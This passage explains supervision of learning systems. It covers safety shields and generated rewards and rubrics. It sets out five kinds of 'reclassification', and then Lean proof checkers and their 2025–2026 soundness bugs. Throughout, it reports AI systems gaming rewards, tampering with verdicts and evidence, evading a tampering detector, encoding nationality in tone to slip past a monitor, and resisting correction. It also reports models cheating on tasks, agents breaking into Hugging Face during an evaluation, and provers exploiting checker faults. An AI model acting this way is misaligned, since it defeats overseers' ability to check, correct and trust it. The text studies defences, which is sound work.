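If the probabilities in the model are unknown, a shield can estimate them during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The system estimates a range for each probability from the learner's experience and recomputes the shield at regular intervals. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one assumes 10% and allows it.

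If the shield blocks an action because its risk is unknown, the learner never tries it and the risk estimate never improves. The system therefore lets the learner ignore the shield in its random exploratory steps, which make up 5% of all steps. This improves the estimates but leaves the learner unshielded for part of its training. Even with this exception, updating the shield more often could make the final policy less safe. In a simulation where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the system updated the shield every 250 episodes, but in 7.0% when it did so every 2,000. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that cautious shields did poorly in this task for a related reason: the learner finds a mediocre route early, and the shield then keeps it there because other routes look more uncertain.

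How far the shield looks ahead also matters. In a task called crossroads, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at every step. Both are 100 steps long. In another, called gravity, it visits checkpoints around a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the shield calculated risk:

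| Steps considered | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A shield that considered 50 steps did nothing to prevent the danger at the crossroads. In gravity, each increase in safety reduced the reward, and at 200 steps little was left. A supervisor that chooses these settings partly decides what the learner can achieve.

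Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, show how the guarantee weakens as the supervisor has less information about its environment. Their system trains a second policy only to stay safe. The shield lets the main learner take an action only if the safe policy could then keep the risk of a violation below a small allowance for that step. For a total risk of 5% over 100 steps, each step's allowance is 0.05%. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If the system has to estimate them, the guarantee becomes statistical. If it learns the risks directly, without a model, the guarantee is only that its risk estimates will eventually be correct, which doesn't cover mistakes early in training. These proofs apply to environments with finitely many states and actions. In the version that uses deep networks, safety depends on the learned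 model being well calibrated.

### Supervisors that generate their own guidance

In all these cases, people wrote the potential or the model. A supervisor can also produce guidance from what its learners report. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) tested this with simulated agents that had to settle on a shared convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. In each round, every agent played a two-player game with a neighbour. In one of the harder games, each agent chose one of six actions. If both chose the same action, they earned 10 points each for four of the actions and 7 each for the other two. If they chose different actions, they earned nothing or lost 30 points each, depending on the actions.

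Each group of agents had a supervisor that collected its subordinates' actions and rewards. The supervisor estimated the value of each action, subtracted the average over all actions, and divided by the standard deviation. If the score was below −0.5, the supervisor issued a rule forbidding the action in the next round. The scores also served as suggestions. A subordinate multiplied its own estimate for an action by 1 + 0.01 × the score, so a score of 1 raised a positive estimate by only 1%. It also explored less after choosing a recommended action and more after choosing a discouraged one.

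The groups with supervisors settled on one of the 10-point conventions. Two earlier methods, one of which also used supervisors, took longer and settled on a 7-point convention. Agents without supervisors still reached the best convention in a smaller game with three actions, though more slowly, but failed to reach it with six actions.

They also failed when Yang and colleagues removed a different component, which gave an action extra credit for the best reward it had earned and how often it had earned that reward. The payoffs may explain why. Against a partner choosing at random, each of the four best actions earns (10 − 90)/6 ≈ −13.3 points on average, because three of the partner's six possible choices lose 30 points. The two lesser actions earn 7/6 ≈ 1.2. A supervisor that relied on these averages would give the four best actions scores of about −0.71 and forbid them all. Its subordinates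 would then stop trying those actions, so their reports would not correct the mistake. The suggestions alone would do much less damage, since a score of −0.71 changes a subordinate's estimate by less than 1%.

Hierarchy also gives a bad supervisor more influence. Yang and colleagues replaced some agents with ones that always chose the same action, whatever the reward. The population adopted that action sooner when these agents were supervisors than when they were subordinates. When some supervisors stopped working instead, the leaderless agents and the remaining groups still reached a convention, but took longer.

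### When language models write the guidance

Large language models can write much richer guidance than a list of scores. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a task description and the environment's source code, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions as programs. A separate learner trained on each one, and the system scored the trained policies with a fixed measure of success, such as how far a robot had run. It then gave GPT-4 the best candidate and a record of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and asked for improved versions. The resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

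GPT-4's rewards didn't have to be differences of a potential, so a reward could still teach a robot to go in circles, as in the bicycle problem. Training wouldn't necessarily expose the fault, but the resulting policy would score badly on a fixed measure separate from the reward, and the system would then discard that reward. If the measure was wrong, many rounds of revision would fit the rewards more closely to the error.

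*AlphaEvolve* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies the same cycle to programs in general. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the result, and the best programs become examples in later prompts. In some mathematical problems, the programs are search heuristics that look for the desired mathematical object. One program from the system schedules jobs in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. One can check such a scheme exactly, so it doesn't matter how strange the heuristic that found it was. A scheduling rule's success depends more on whether the simulated workload resembles the real one.

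Grading criteria are riskier to generate than hints, because a grader uses them to decide the reward. If a language model writes a rubric for answers to medical questions and omits a requirement, an answer can be counted as correct without meeting it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had strong models write criteria for each question. They found that models trained with criteria based on an expert's reference answer performed better than models trained with criteria written without one. The reference answer gave the supervisor information it might otherwise have lacked, but it couldn't guarantee that the criteria penalised every kind of bad answer.

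Revising a rubric can solve this problem only if the revision uses some outside evidence, such as expert judgments of complete answers. The learner's scores aren't enough, because they come from the rubric itself. A supervisor that rates its own heuristics, as the early discovery program Eurisko did, also needs outside evidence.

Generated guidance is most useful where good ideas are hard to find but results are easy to check, as in matrix multiplication and much of formal proof. There, a language model can help even if most of its suggestions are wrong. If the model also writes the test, or turns its estimates into prohibitions, its mistakes can shape the learner and leave no evidence that they were mistakes. Suggestions that only weakly constrain the learner, such as the written principles that developers give to language models, are safer in this respect, but the learner may also ignore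 good ones.

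## How a learner can change which results count as correct

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, searched for new concepts and heuristics in mathematics, circuit design, war games and other fields. It gave each heuristic a score of up to 1,000, called its worth, based on how useful the heuristic had been. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, soon had a worth of 999. Nobody could see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

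H59 could do this because Eurisko had no separate level for judging heuristics. Lenat had argued in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980) that a program could write rules about rules in the same form as rules about its subject, and run both with the same interpreter. For example, a general rule that replaces the part of a construction that uses the most resources with more specialised versions can apply to a laboratory procedure, a mathematical function or another heuristic. Eurisko followed this plan, so its heuristics could edit almost anything in the program, including the records that determined their own worth. Lenat found such tricks "particularly difficult" to prevent, because heuristics with full access to the code could also change any safeguard he added. He finally created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

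A separate level blocks H59 because only protected code can write the list of discoverers. Suppose another heuristic, R, produces a valuable conjecture. The protected code keeps its own log of which heuristic was running at the time, so it lists R as the discoverer. H59 can still run, but it can't add its name. Protecting only the formula for worth would not have been enough, because H59 falsified the record the formula used, not the formula itself. Even a separate level wouldn't stop a heuristic that really did produce many conjectures of a type the formula overrated.

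### Five kinds of reclassification

To define reclassification exactly, let *C*(*r*) be 1 if a result *r* meets the supervisor's correctness condition and 0 if it doesn't, and let *V*(*r*) be 1 if *r* ends up counting as correct and 0 if it doesn't. Reclassification is any case where

*V*(*r*) ≠ *C*(*r*) because of something the learner did or learned

A hardware fault that flips a stored verdict causes an error, but not reclassification. The condition must also be the one the supervisor fixed before the learner acted. Otherwise, a learner could persuade its supervisor to lower the standard and then meet it. The supervisor can still revise the condition for its own reasons.

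There are five ways this can happen:

- Verdict tampering changes the verdict, the record of it, or the program that computes it. An agent that edits the file containing its score is tampering with a verdict.
- Evidence tampering leaves the checker alone but falsifies what the checker sees. H59 did this to Eurisko's rating formula.
- Error exploitation means producing results that an untouched checker gets wrong even though its evidence is accurate. The answer consisting of a single colon, which some grader models accepted, is an example.
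- Grader influence changes the judgment of a person or model that does the grading. The grader would have judged the same content differently without the flattery, pressure or misleading argument.
- Concept mismatch occurs when the learner acquires a concept of correctness that agrees with the supervisor's on every training case but not on others.

The boundaries depend on the correctness condition, as another example from Eurisko shows. Lenat used the program to design fleets for the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, and its fleets won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the rules defined winning, so these ships were correct.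 If he had wanted good designs for a real navy and had used the game to check them, Eurisko would have been exploiting the game's errors with the same ships.

A learner's influence on its grader can be hard to recognise when correctness depends on what the grader wants. Suppose an automated assistant is meant to satisfy its user, and it gradually shifts the user's preferences towards things that are easy to provide. The user's high ratings would then be sincere, and wrong only when judged by the user's earlier preferences.

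Unlike the other kinds, concept mismatch can occur even when every verdict during training is right. Suppose there are 20 possible cases, each either correct or incorrect, and training covers 15 of them. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to classify the other five, and all 32 fit the training record. For example, a robot trained to fetch diamonds in rooms where the diamond always lies to the right of the rocks may learn to fetch whatever lies furthest to the right. It will then bring back a rock if a room has one to the right of the diamond.

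### Intent and selection

None of the five kinds strictly requires intent, if intent means choosing an action because of its predicted effect on a verdict, and H59 made no predictions. Selection alone is enough if a learner stumbles on a behaviour that earns a good verdict and training then makes that behaviour more common. Error exploitation and flattery often arise this way, because a learner can discover them through small variations in ordinary answers. Concept mismatch requires no discovery, since the learner only has to fit its examples.

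Tampering with verdicts or evidence usually takes more steps, though in Eurisko one new rule was enough. If it takes ten particular actions in a row, and a learner that explores at random picks each with a probability of one in ten, about one attempt in ten billion will succeed. Training can't reinforce tampering that never happens. A learner that can plan could find the same sequence without trying it first, so the absence of tampering in tests of weak learners is little evidence that stronger ones won't tamper.

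### When a learner gains by tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) work out when a learner would gain from altering its verdicts or its evidence. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph with squares for the learner's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow from a circle to another circle or a diamond means that the first may affect the second. An arrow into a square shows what the learner knows when it makes that decision.

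A learner has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event increases its observed reward. In the diagram, this is possible only if the event lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but it can't prove that there is one, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, Θₜ the current settings of the program that computes rewards, and Θ* the settings the designer intended. Then

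observed reward = *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ*)

The designer wants the learner to earn reward by using its actions to change the state. If its actions can also change the settings that affect reward, the learner may earn more by changing those settings.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where a learner pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it observes a reward of

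*d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *k* × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended settings are *d* = 1 and *k* = −1, so only diamonds are worth collecting. By mistake, the program starts with settings that reward rocks instead. Visiting the user's square corrects them, but the learner can also flip either setting by standing on another square. An optimal ordinary learner sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes 3 points per step, although the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

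Evidence tampering works similarly. In a second version of the grid, the reward program counts the diamonds visible in the goal area, and the learner sees only four squares at a time. The learner can also add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures stuck on a camera lens. The plan with the highest observed reward is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

If the learner navigates with the same camera, the pictures block its view too, so tampering makes navigation harder. Giving the reward program its own camera removes this drawback and, as Everitt and colleagues note, strengthens the incentive to tamper. A separate camera therefore helps only if the learner can't easily reach it.

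### Judging plans by the current reward function

One way to remove the incentive for verdict tampering is to change how the learner evaluates its plans. An ordinary learner at time *k* maximises the rewards it expects to observe,

*R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

A current-reward-function learner simulates the same future states but scores all of them with the settings it has now:

*R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

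Changing the settings later doesn't increase this sum. If the settings now give −1 for a diamond, a plan that first flips them and then collects the diamond still scores −1 for it. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

A learner that predicts it will follow new settings after a correction may still try to prevent the correction to protect its present goal. In the grid, such a learner avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. It no longer tampers to increase its reward, but it keeps its supervisor from correcting a faulty correctness condition. The remedy is to have the learner plan as if its present settings would govern all its later actions, even though they may not. This version neither seeks nor avoids the user. In the grid, it passes the user's square, receives the correction and collects diamonds as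 intended.

These conclusions rest on assumptions that may fail in practice. The reward must depend only on the state of the world, and the settings must affect the world only through the learner's actions. If others can read the settings, for example, a learner may change them to convince others that it will cooperate. The evidence so far consists of arguments from diagrams and worked grid examples, with no measurements on trained systems. The method also has drawbacks. A learner that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them, and it has no reason to protect its settings from accidental damage.

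Evidence tampering needs a different remedy, because fake diamonds satisfy the current settings as well as any later ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the learner's beliefs about the world. A learner that has stuck pictures of diamonds on its lens still needs accurate beliefs about where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see when the pictures come off. A reward based on those beliefs doesn't count the pictures as diamonds. This is difficult because the reward program has to interpret the learner's internal numbers, and training can change what they mean. The pair (0.9, 0.1) may mean 90% confidence in one state before further training and 90% confidence in the opposite state afterwards.

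Another option is for the learner to treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Accurate feedback then helps the learner meet its objective, so it has no incentive to falsify that feedback. However, it might obtain the feedback by interrogating the user against their will. If its assumptions about how people give feedback are wrong, it may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

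### Decoupled approval

In ordinary training, if an action corrupts the feedback, all the feedback the learner gets about that action is corrupted. This is a weakness even when the learner doesn't plan. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action the learner takes from the action the supervisor judges.

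Approval is the supervisor's numerical rating of how good an action is in a given state, including its long-term consequences. Because approval already accounts for these consequences, the learner maximises it one step at a time and ignores later feedback. At each step, the learner independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then updates the policy using that rating.

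Suppose a learner can work, which deserves approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. In ordinary training, it observes 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose it is trained with decoupled approval and currently picks each action half the time. Feedback averages 1 + 5 = 6 on the query "work" and 0 + 5 = 5 on the query "tamper", because the learner is tampering in half the cases for either query. Tampering raises both averages equally, so working keeps its 1-point advantage and the learner moves towards working.

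The general proof has the same structure. Let δ(*k*) be the true approval of a queried action *k*, let *c* be the corruption, and let *g*(*k*) be the direction that makes *k* more probable (the gradient of the logarithm of its probability). The average update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) *g*(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) *g*(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[*g*(*k*)]

The last term splits into a product because *c* depends on the action taken, and the learner drew the queried action independently of the action taken. The probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so the average of *g*(*k*) is zero and only the uncorrupted update remains.

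This requires the corruption to be the same whichever action the learner asks about. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and name "self-aggrandizing" actions as an exception. Suppose tampering adds 10 points only to feedback about tampering. If the learner tampers with probability *p*, feedback about tampering averages 10*p* points, while feedback about work averages 1. Training then discourages tampering if *p* is below 10% and encourages it above that. Decoupling might therefore keep such an action rare if it starts out rare, but it could not remove an established habit.

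Uesato and colleagues ran the experiments in a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks encoded the learner's numerical feedback. The learner could push or throw these blocks. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then a large apple worth 10, which lay behind a locked door. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They trained learners by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and by policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

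| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

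Most of the improvement came from maximising approval one step at a time. Approval learners without decoupling collected apples normally and never went looking for the blocks, but tampered when they came across them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to that of a learner that could gain nothing from moving the blocks. The last 6% is therefore probably mostly accidental.

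The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an ordinary learner that had not trained against it, but it did badly when used in training. There, it ended episodes early and subtracted reward when it detected tampering. The new learner eventually found that it could avoid detection by turning back and forth between the blocks and moving each one slightly. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Training had added error exploitation to evidence tampering, because the learner now also exploited the detector's errors.

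The results depend on an unusually good supervisor. A network that had already learned the task from true rewards gave the approval, and training took roughly 100 million steps. People can't answer that many queries, and they would have to judge actions nobody had taken by imagining the consequences. The table's figures average only two training runs per method, though those runs gave similar results except with ordinary rewards.

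### MONA

Decoupled approval protects a learner's feedback from its current action. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address plans where an early action prepares a later reward. They call such a plan a multi-step reward hack if it earns a high return in an undesired way and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the learner is trained to optimize only one step ahead, and the supervisor considers the longer-term effects of its actions.

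An ordinary learner chooses an action to maximise the reward it earns now plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA learner maximises only

immediate reward + supervisor's approval

The approval is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It has to come from the supervisor's own judgment, before anyone sees how the action turned out.

In one of the test environments, a learner has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The learner earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per step. If it first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both into the hole. The extra point outweighs the step penalty as long as the detour takes fewer than 100 steps. Ordinary training credits the step that blocked the camera with the value of that later point. Under MONA, that step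 earns −0.01 plus whatever approval the supervisor gives. A supervisor that sees no use in blocking the camera gives none, even if it doesn't realise that this is a form of tampering.

The supervisor's approval resembles a potential-based bonus, but those bonuses cancel out only over a whole path, and a MONA learner optimizes just one step ahead. The supervisor's estimate therefore determines what the learner does. If the supervisor wrongly thinks a good route is a dead end, more training won't correct the mistake.

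Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. A grader checked that the tests were valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. The MONA-trained model earned less observed reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

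In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision matched nationality in every case and the sign of the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, but scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, and described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score dropped sharply. The MONA-trained model's score hardly changed and was about as high as a model could reach without using nationality.

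In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still encoded nationality in tone, which suggests that the monitor did not teach it to hide the information. The researchers think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Another experiment shows why approval must not depend on outcomes. The researchers replaced the language model that judged the rewritten application with a frozen copy of the decision-maker, and used the result as approval. The learner soon found a tone that led the frozen copy to decide by nationality, and the reward hack returned. A supervisor that improves its judgments by observing outcomes may therefore reintroduce the problem.

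MONA's main drawback is that the learner won't discover good strategies that its supervisor can't recognize as good in advance. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and which a MONA learner would probably never have learned. The supervisor's approval doesn't need to be perfect, though. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to it in the box-pushing task, a learner that looked somewhat further ahead could still do well without blocking the camera. With larger errors, the learner had to look further ahead to solve the task, and looking too far ahead made it block the camera again.

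MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. A causal influence diagram shows that a MONA learner has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, though not later states or rewards. If a misleading explanation wins approval, training will reinforce it. Designers can choose steps small enough for the supervisor to judge accurately, but this makes the learner even more dependent on the supervisor's plans.

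### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

When Everitt and colleagues analysed reward tampering, most learners were incapable of serious tampering. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues still thought MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems and recommended better monitoring first. Evidence since then suggests the problem is more immediate, though it doesn't show that MONA would solve it.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to misbehave in other situations, including by undermining safety research. The grades on the programming tasks therefore affected behaviour that the graders were not judging. A supervisor that tolerates some cheating because it does little harm on the task itself may underestimate the total harm.

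Reclassification also affects people who only want to measure a system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June 2026, METR gave separate estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under three ways of scoring attempts where the model had cheated, and did not regard the figures as robust. The model looks more capable if cheating counts as success than if it counts as failure. A single figure can therefore describe the model's ability only after someone decides what the tasks were meant to test.

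METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during an evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. This behaviour fits better with agents that reason about how their results will be judged than with a lucky accident that training reinforced at that moment. However, earlier training may have selected for a habit of taking an interest in scorers.

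### What design can exclude

A designer can remove either a learner's ability to change which results count as correct or its reason to do so. Current-reward-function planning, decoupled approval and MONA remove the reason, which matters most when the designer can't remove the ability. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable learner may find a way around most defences. This worry is reasonable for an agent with broad access to computers, but less pressing for a prover that can only submit text to a checker on another machine.

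| Kind | What can exclude it | How a supervisor could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict tampering | A checker and record the learner can't alter | Run a clean copy of the checker on the stored results |
| Evidence tampering | A checker that examines the complete result directly | Gather new evidence by a route the learner can't reach |
| Error exploitation | A sound checker | Use a different checker or an independent audit |
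| Grader influence | A checker that applies fixed rules mechanically | Ask a new grader to judge the content without the persuasion |
| Concept mismatch | Training cases that cover every case in use | Test the learner on new kinds of cases |

Formal proof can meet the conditions for the first four rows, apart from possible faults in the checker. The proof is the whole result, so nobody has to rely on a camera or a report about it. A mechanical checker isn't swayed by flattery, and it can run where the prover has no access. A vehicle's safety monitor can have a protected record too, but it depends on sensors for information about the road, so evidence tampering can only be made harder or less rewarding. No sound checker exists for answers in ordinary language, so error exploitation and grader influence can also be made less frequent but not ruled out.

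A supervisor can't detect any of the five kinds from the stored verdicts alone. Verdict tampering comes closest to being detectable this way, since rechecking the same results with a clean copy of the checker exposes the discrepancy. Rechecking doesn't help if the stored evidence is false or the checker makes the same mistake every time. With concept mismatch, even a perfect audit of the training verdicts finds no errors, because the verdicts are all correct.

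Concept mismatch is less dangerous in a hierarchy that keeps checking results after training ends. If a prover has learned a wrong idea of what makes a proof valid, Lean rejects its bad proofs and the prover wastes computing time. But if people remove the checker because the learner has a perfect record, the learner's own concept determines in practice which results count as correct.

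## Proof checkers above learned provers

A proof checker above a learned prover is the closest existing example of a hierarchy in which the learner can't change which results count as correct. The idea is older than learned provers, and for decades its main problems were programming errors and lack of memory. Since 2025, provers and language models have also been finding flaws in the checkers.

### Theorems as a protected data type

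Robin Milner built the proof assistant Stanford LCF in 1972. It stored every proof in full, and the proofs soon filled the memory of a computer that could address little more than 1 MB (Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems but discard the proof steps once they had been carried out.

Milner made theorems a protected data type to guarantee that each one had been proved, even though the system didn't store the proofs. Other parts of the program can use theorems, but only a small kernel can create them. The kernel provides a few axioms and a few functions, each of which applies one rule of inference. *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson's history of the field, recounts that Milner's group wrote the system in a new programming language, ML, short for "metalanguage". ML's type checker rejects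 any program that presents an ordinary formula as a theorem.

A proof of "P implies that Q implies P" takes three lines and uses two kernel functions. A ⊢ B denotes the theorem that B follows from the assumption A. The function assume(P) returns P ⊢ P. The function discharge(P, *t*) takes a theorem *t*, removes P from its assumptions if present, and puts "P →" in front of its conclusion.

| Line | Call | Theorem returned |
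|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* = assume(P) | P ⊢ P |
| 2 | *b* = discharge(Q, *a*) | P ⊢ Q → P |
| 3 | *c* = discharge(P, *b*) | ⊢ P → (Q → P) |

In line 2, Q isn't among the assumptions, which does no harm: if P holds, then "Q implies P" holds too.

Suppose a heuristic chooses the calls badly. If it discharges P before Q, it gets ⊢ Q → (P → P), which is a theorem but not the intended one. If it tries to prove P with no assumptions, it will fail however long it runs, because no sequence of sound rules derives it. A neural network in place of the heuristic can likewise propose any sequence of calls, but it can't declare a theorem on its own, and nobody has to examine the network to know this.

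The guarantee depends on the kernel's functions being right and on ML's type checker having no gaps. The system also reports a theorem without keeping its proof, so a sceptic has nothing to inspect afterwards.

### Finished proof objects

Lean keeps the proof, in the form of the proof term that its kernel checks. The front end, the part of the program that reads what a user or a network writes, assembles this term. For the theorem above, it is

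fun (*p* : P) (*q* : Q) => *p*

This function takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns the proof of P. To check it, the kernel assigns type P to *p* and type Q to *q*. Since the body is *p*, the kernel infers that the function has type P → (Q → P), then compares this type with the statement of the theorem. MIT lecture notes on Lean call everything that helped to build the term, including tactics and language models, "untrusted search".

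A saved term can be checked by a second program. Paulson quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who say that a proof assistant meets the "de Bruijn criterion" if a small independent program can check its proofs. Someone who distrusts Lean's developers can write such a program and needs to trust only that program and the logic. The drawback is that saved terms are large. In the forum discussion that Breitner (2026) opened in *Lean Kernel Arena*, one participant reports that a basic fact about addition, proved in one short line of Lean, takes up 572 lines when exported with the definitions it needs.

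Lean's design also suits a learned prover better than LCF's because a proof term can be sent as text to another machine and checked there. In LCF, a heuristic runs in the same program as the theorems, and only the type checker separates them. Checking proofs separately is optional in Lean, however, and some of the faults described below mattered only to people who had not done it.

### What provers trained on these verdicts can do

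*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (DeepSeek, 2025) shows how much a prover can learn from accept-or-reject verdicts when problems are split into small enough parts. A large general model first writes a proof sketch in Lean, a chain of intermediate claims with the placeholder "sorry" where each proof should go. A small prover then tries to prove each claim separately. When it proves them all, the pieces form a complete proof, which Lean checks. These proofs, paired with the large model's reasoning in ordinary language, became the first training data. Reinforcement learning followed, with Lean's verdict as the reward.

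Early in that stage, the designers added a second reward for proofs that kept the planned intermediate claims. This reward does not measure correctness, but it does little harm as long as proofs must still pass Lean's check. The largest version proved 88.9% of the MiniF2F test problems with up to 8,192 attempts at each, and 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench. In 2026, the simple loop built by Moalla and colleagues, using a general-purpose model, solved all but two.

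Competition problems have since become a poor measure of what these systems can do. In *Lean*, a talk by the system's chief architect, De Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean in February 2026. The converted program passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Later that year, Anthropic announced a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one second per line, without breaks, would take about five months, so in practice only the proof checker will ever go through the whole proof.

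### The faults of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, training a prover exposed a fault in the front end of Lean 4.9.0, which reported success for some proofs that did not establish their theorems. The small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to solve 13 Putnam problems that the large version could not, and the paper's first edition presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. The proofs relied on the fault, and the kernel had not certified them. Because the training loop used the front end's report, it rewarded the prover for these proofs, and the prover learned to exploit the fault. This is error exploitation in the sense used in the last section, and it can occur without intent.

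In 2026, people began deliberately looking for faults with the help of strong models. In March, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for kernel bugs. In July, two faults in Lean's own kernel became public within a week of each other.

Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (22 July 2026), a hostile program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel and so shared its memory. Such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. People who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, were safe. Comparator compares a submission with a trusted copy of the statement and has the exported proof checked separately.

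The other fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every whole number above zero eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's disproof contained no placeholder, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

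The disproof was worthless because it relied on a bug in the Lean kernel. According to extracts from de Moura's account of the incident, posted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. The kernel had failed to type-check certain arguments in definitions of nested data types, such as a tree whose branches are lists of trees. This was a fault only in the implementation of the logic, which was sound. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug because the front end checks those arguments, so triggering it required sending the definition directly to the kernel.

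Nanoda, Bailey's checker, did check the arguments, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug in another check. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda had been fixed, a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean's kernel. The disproof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such a bug had just become available.

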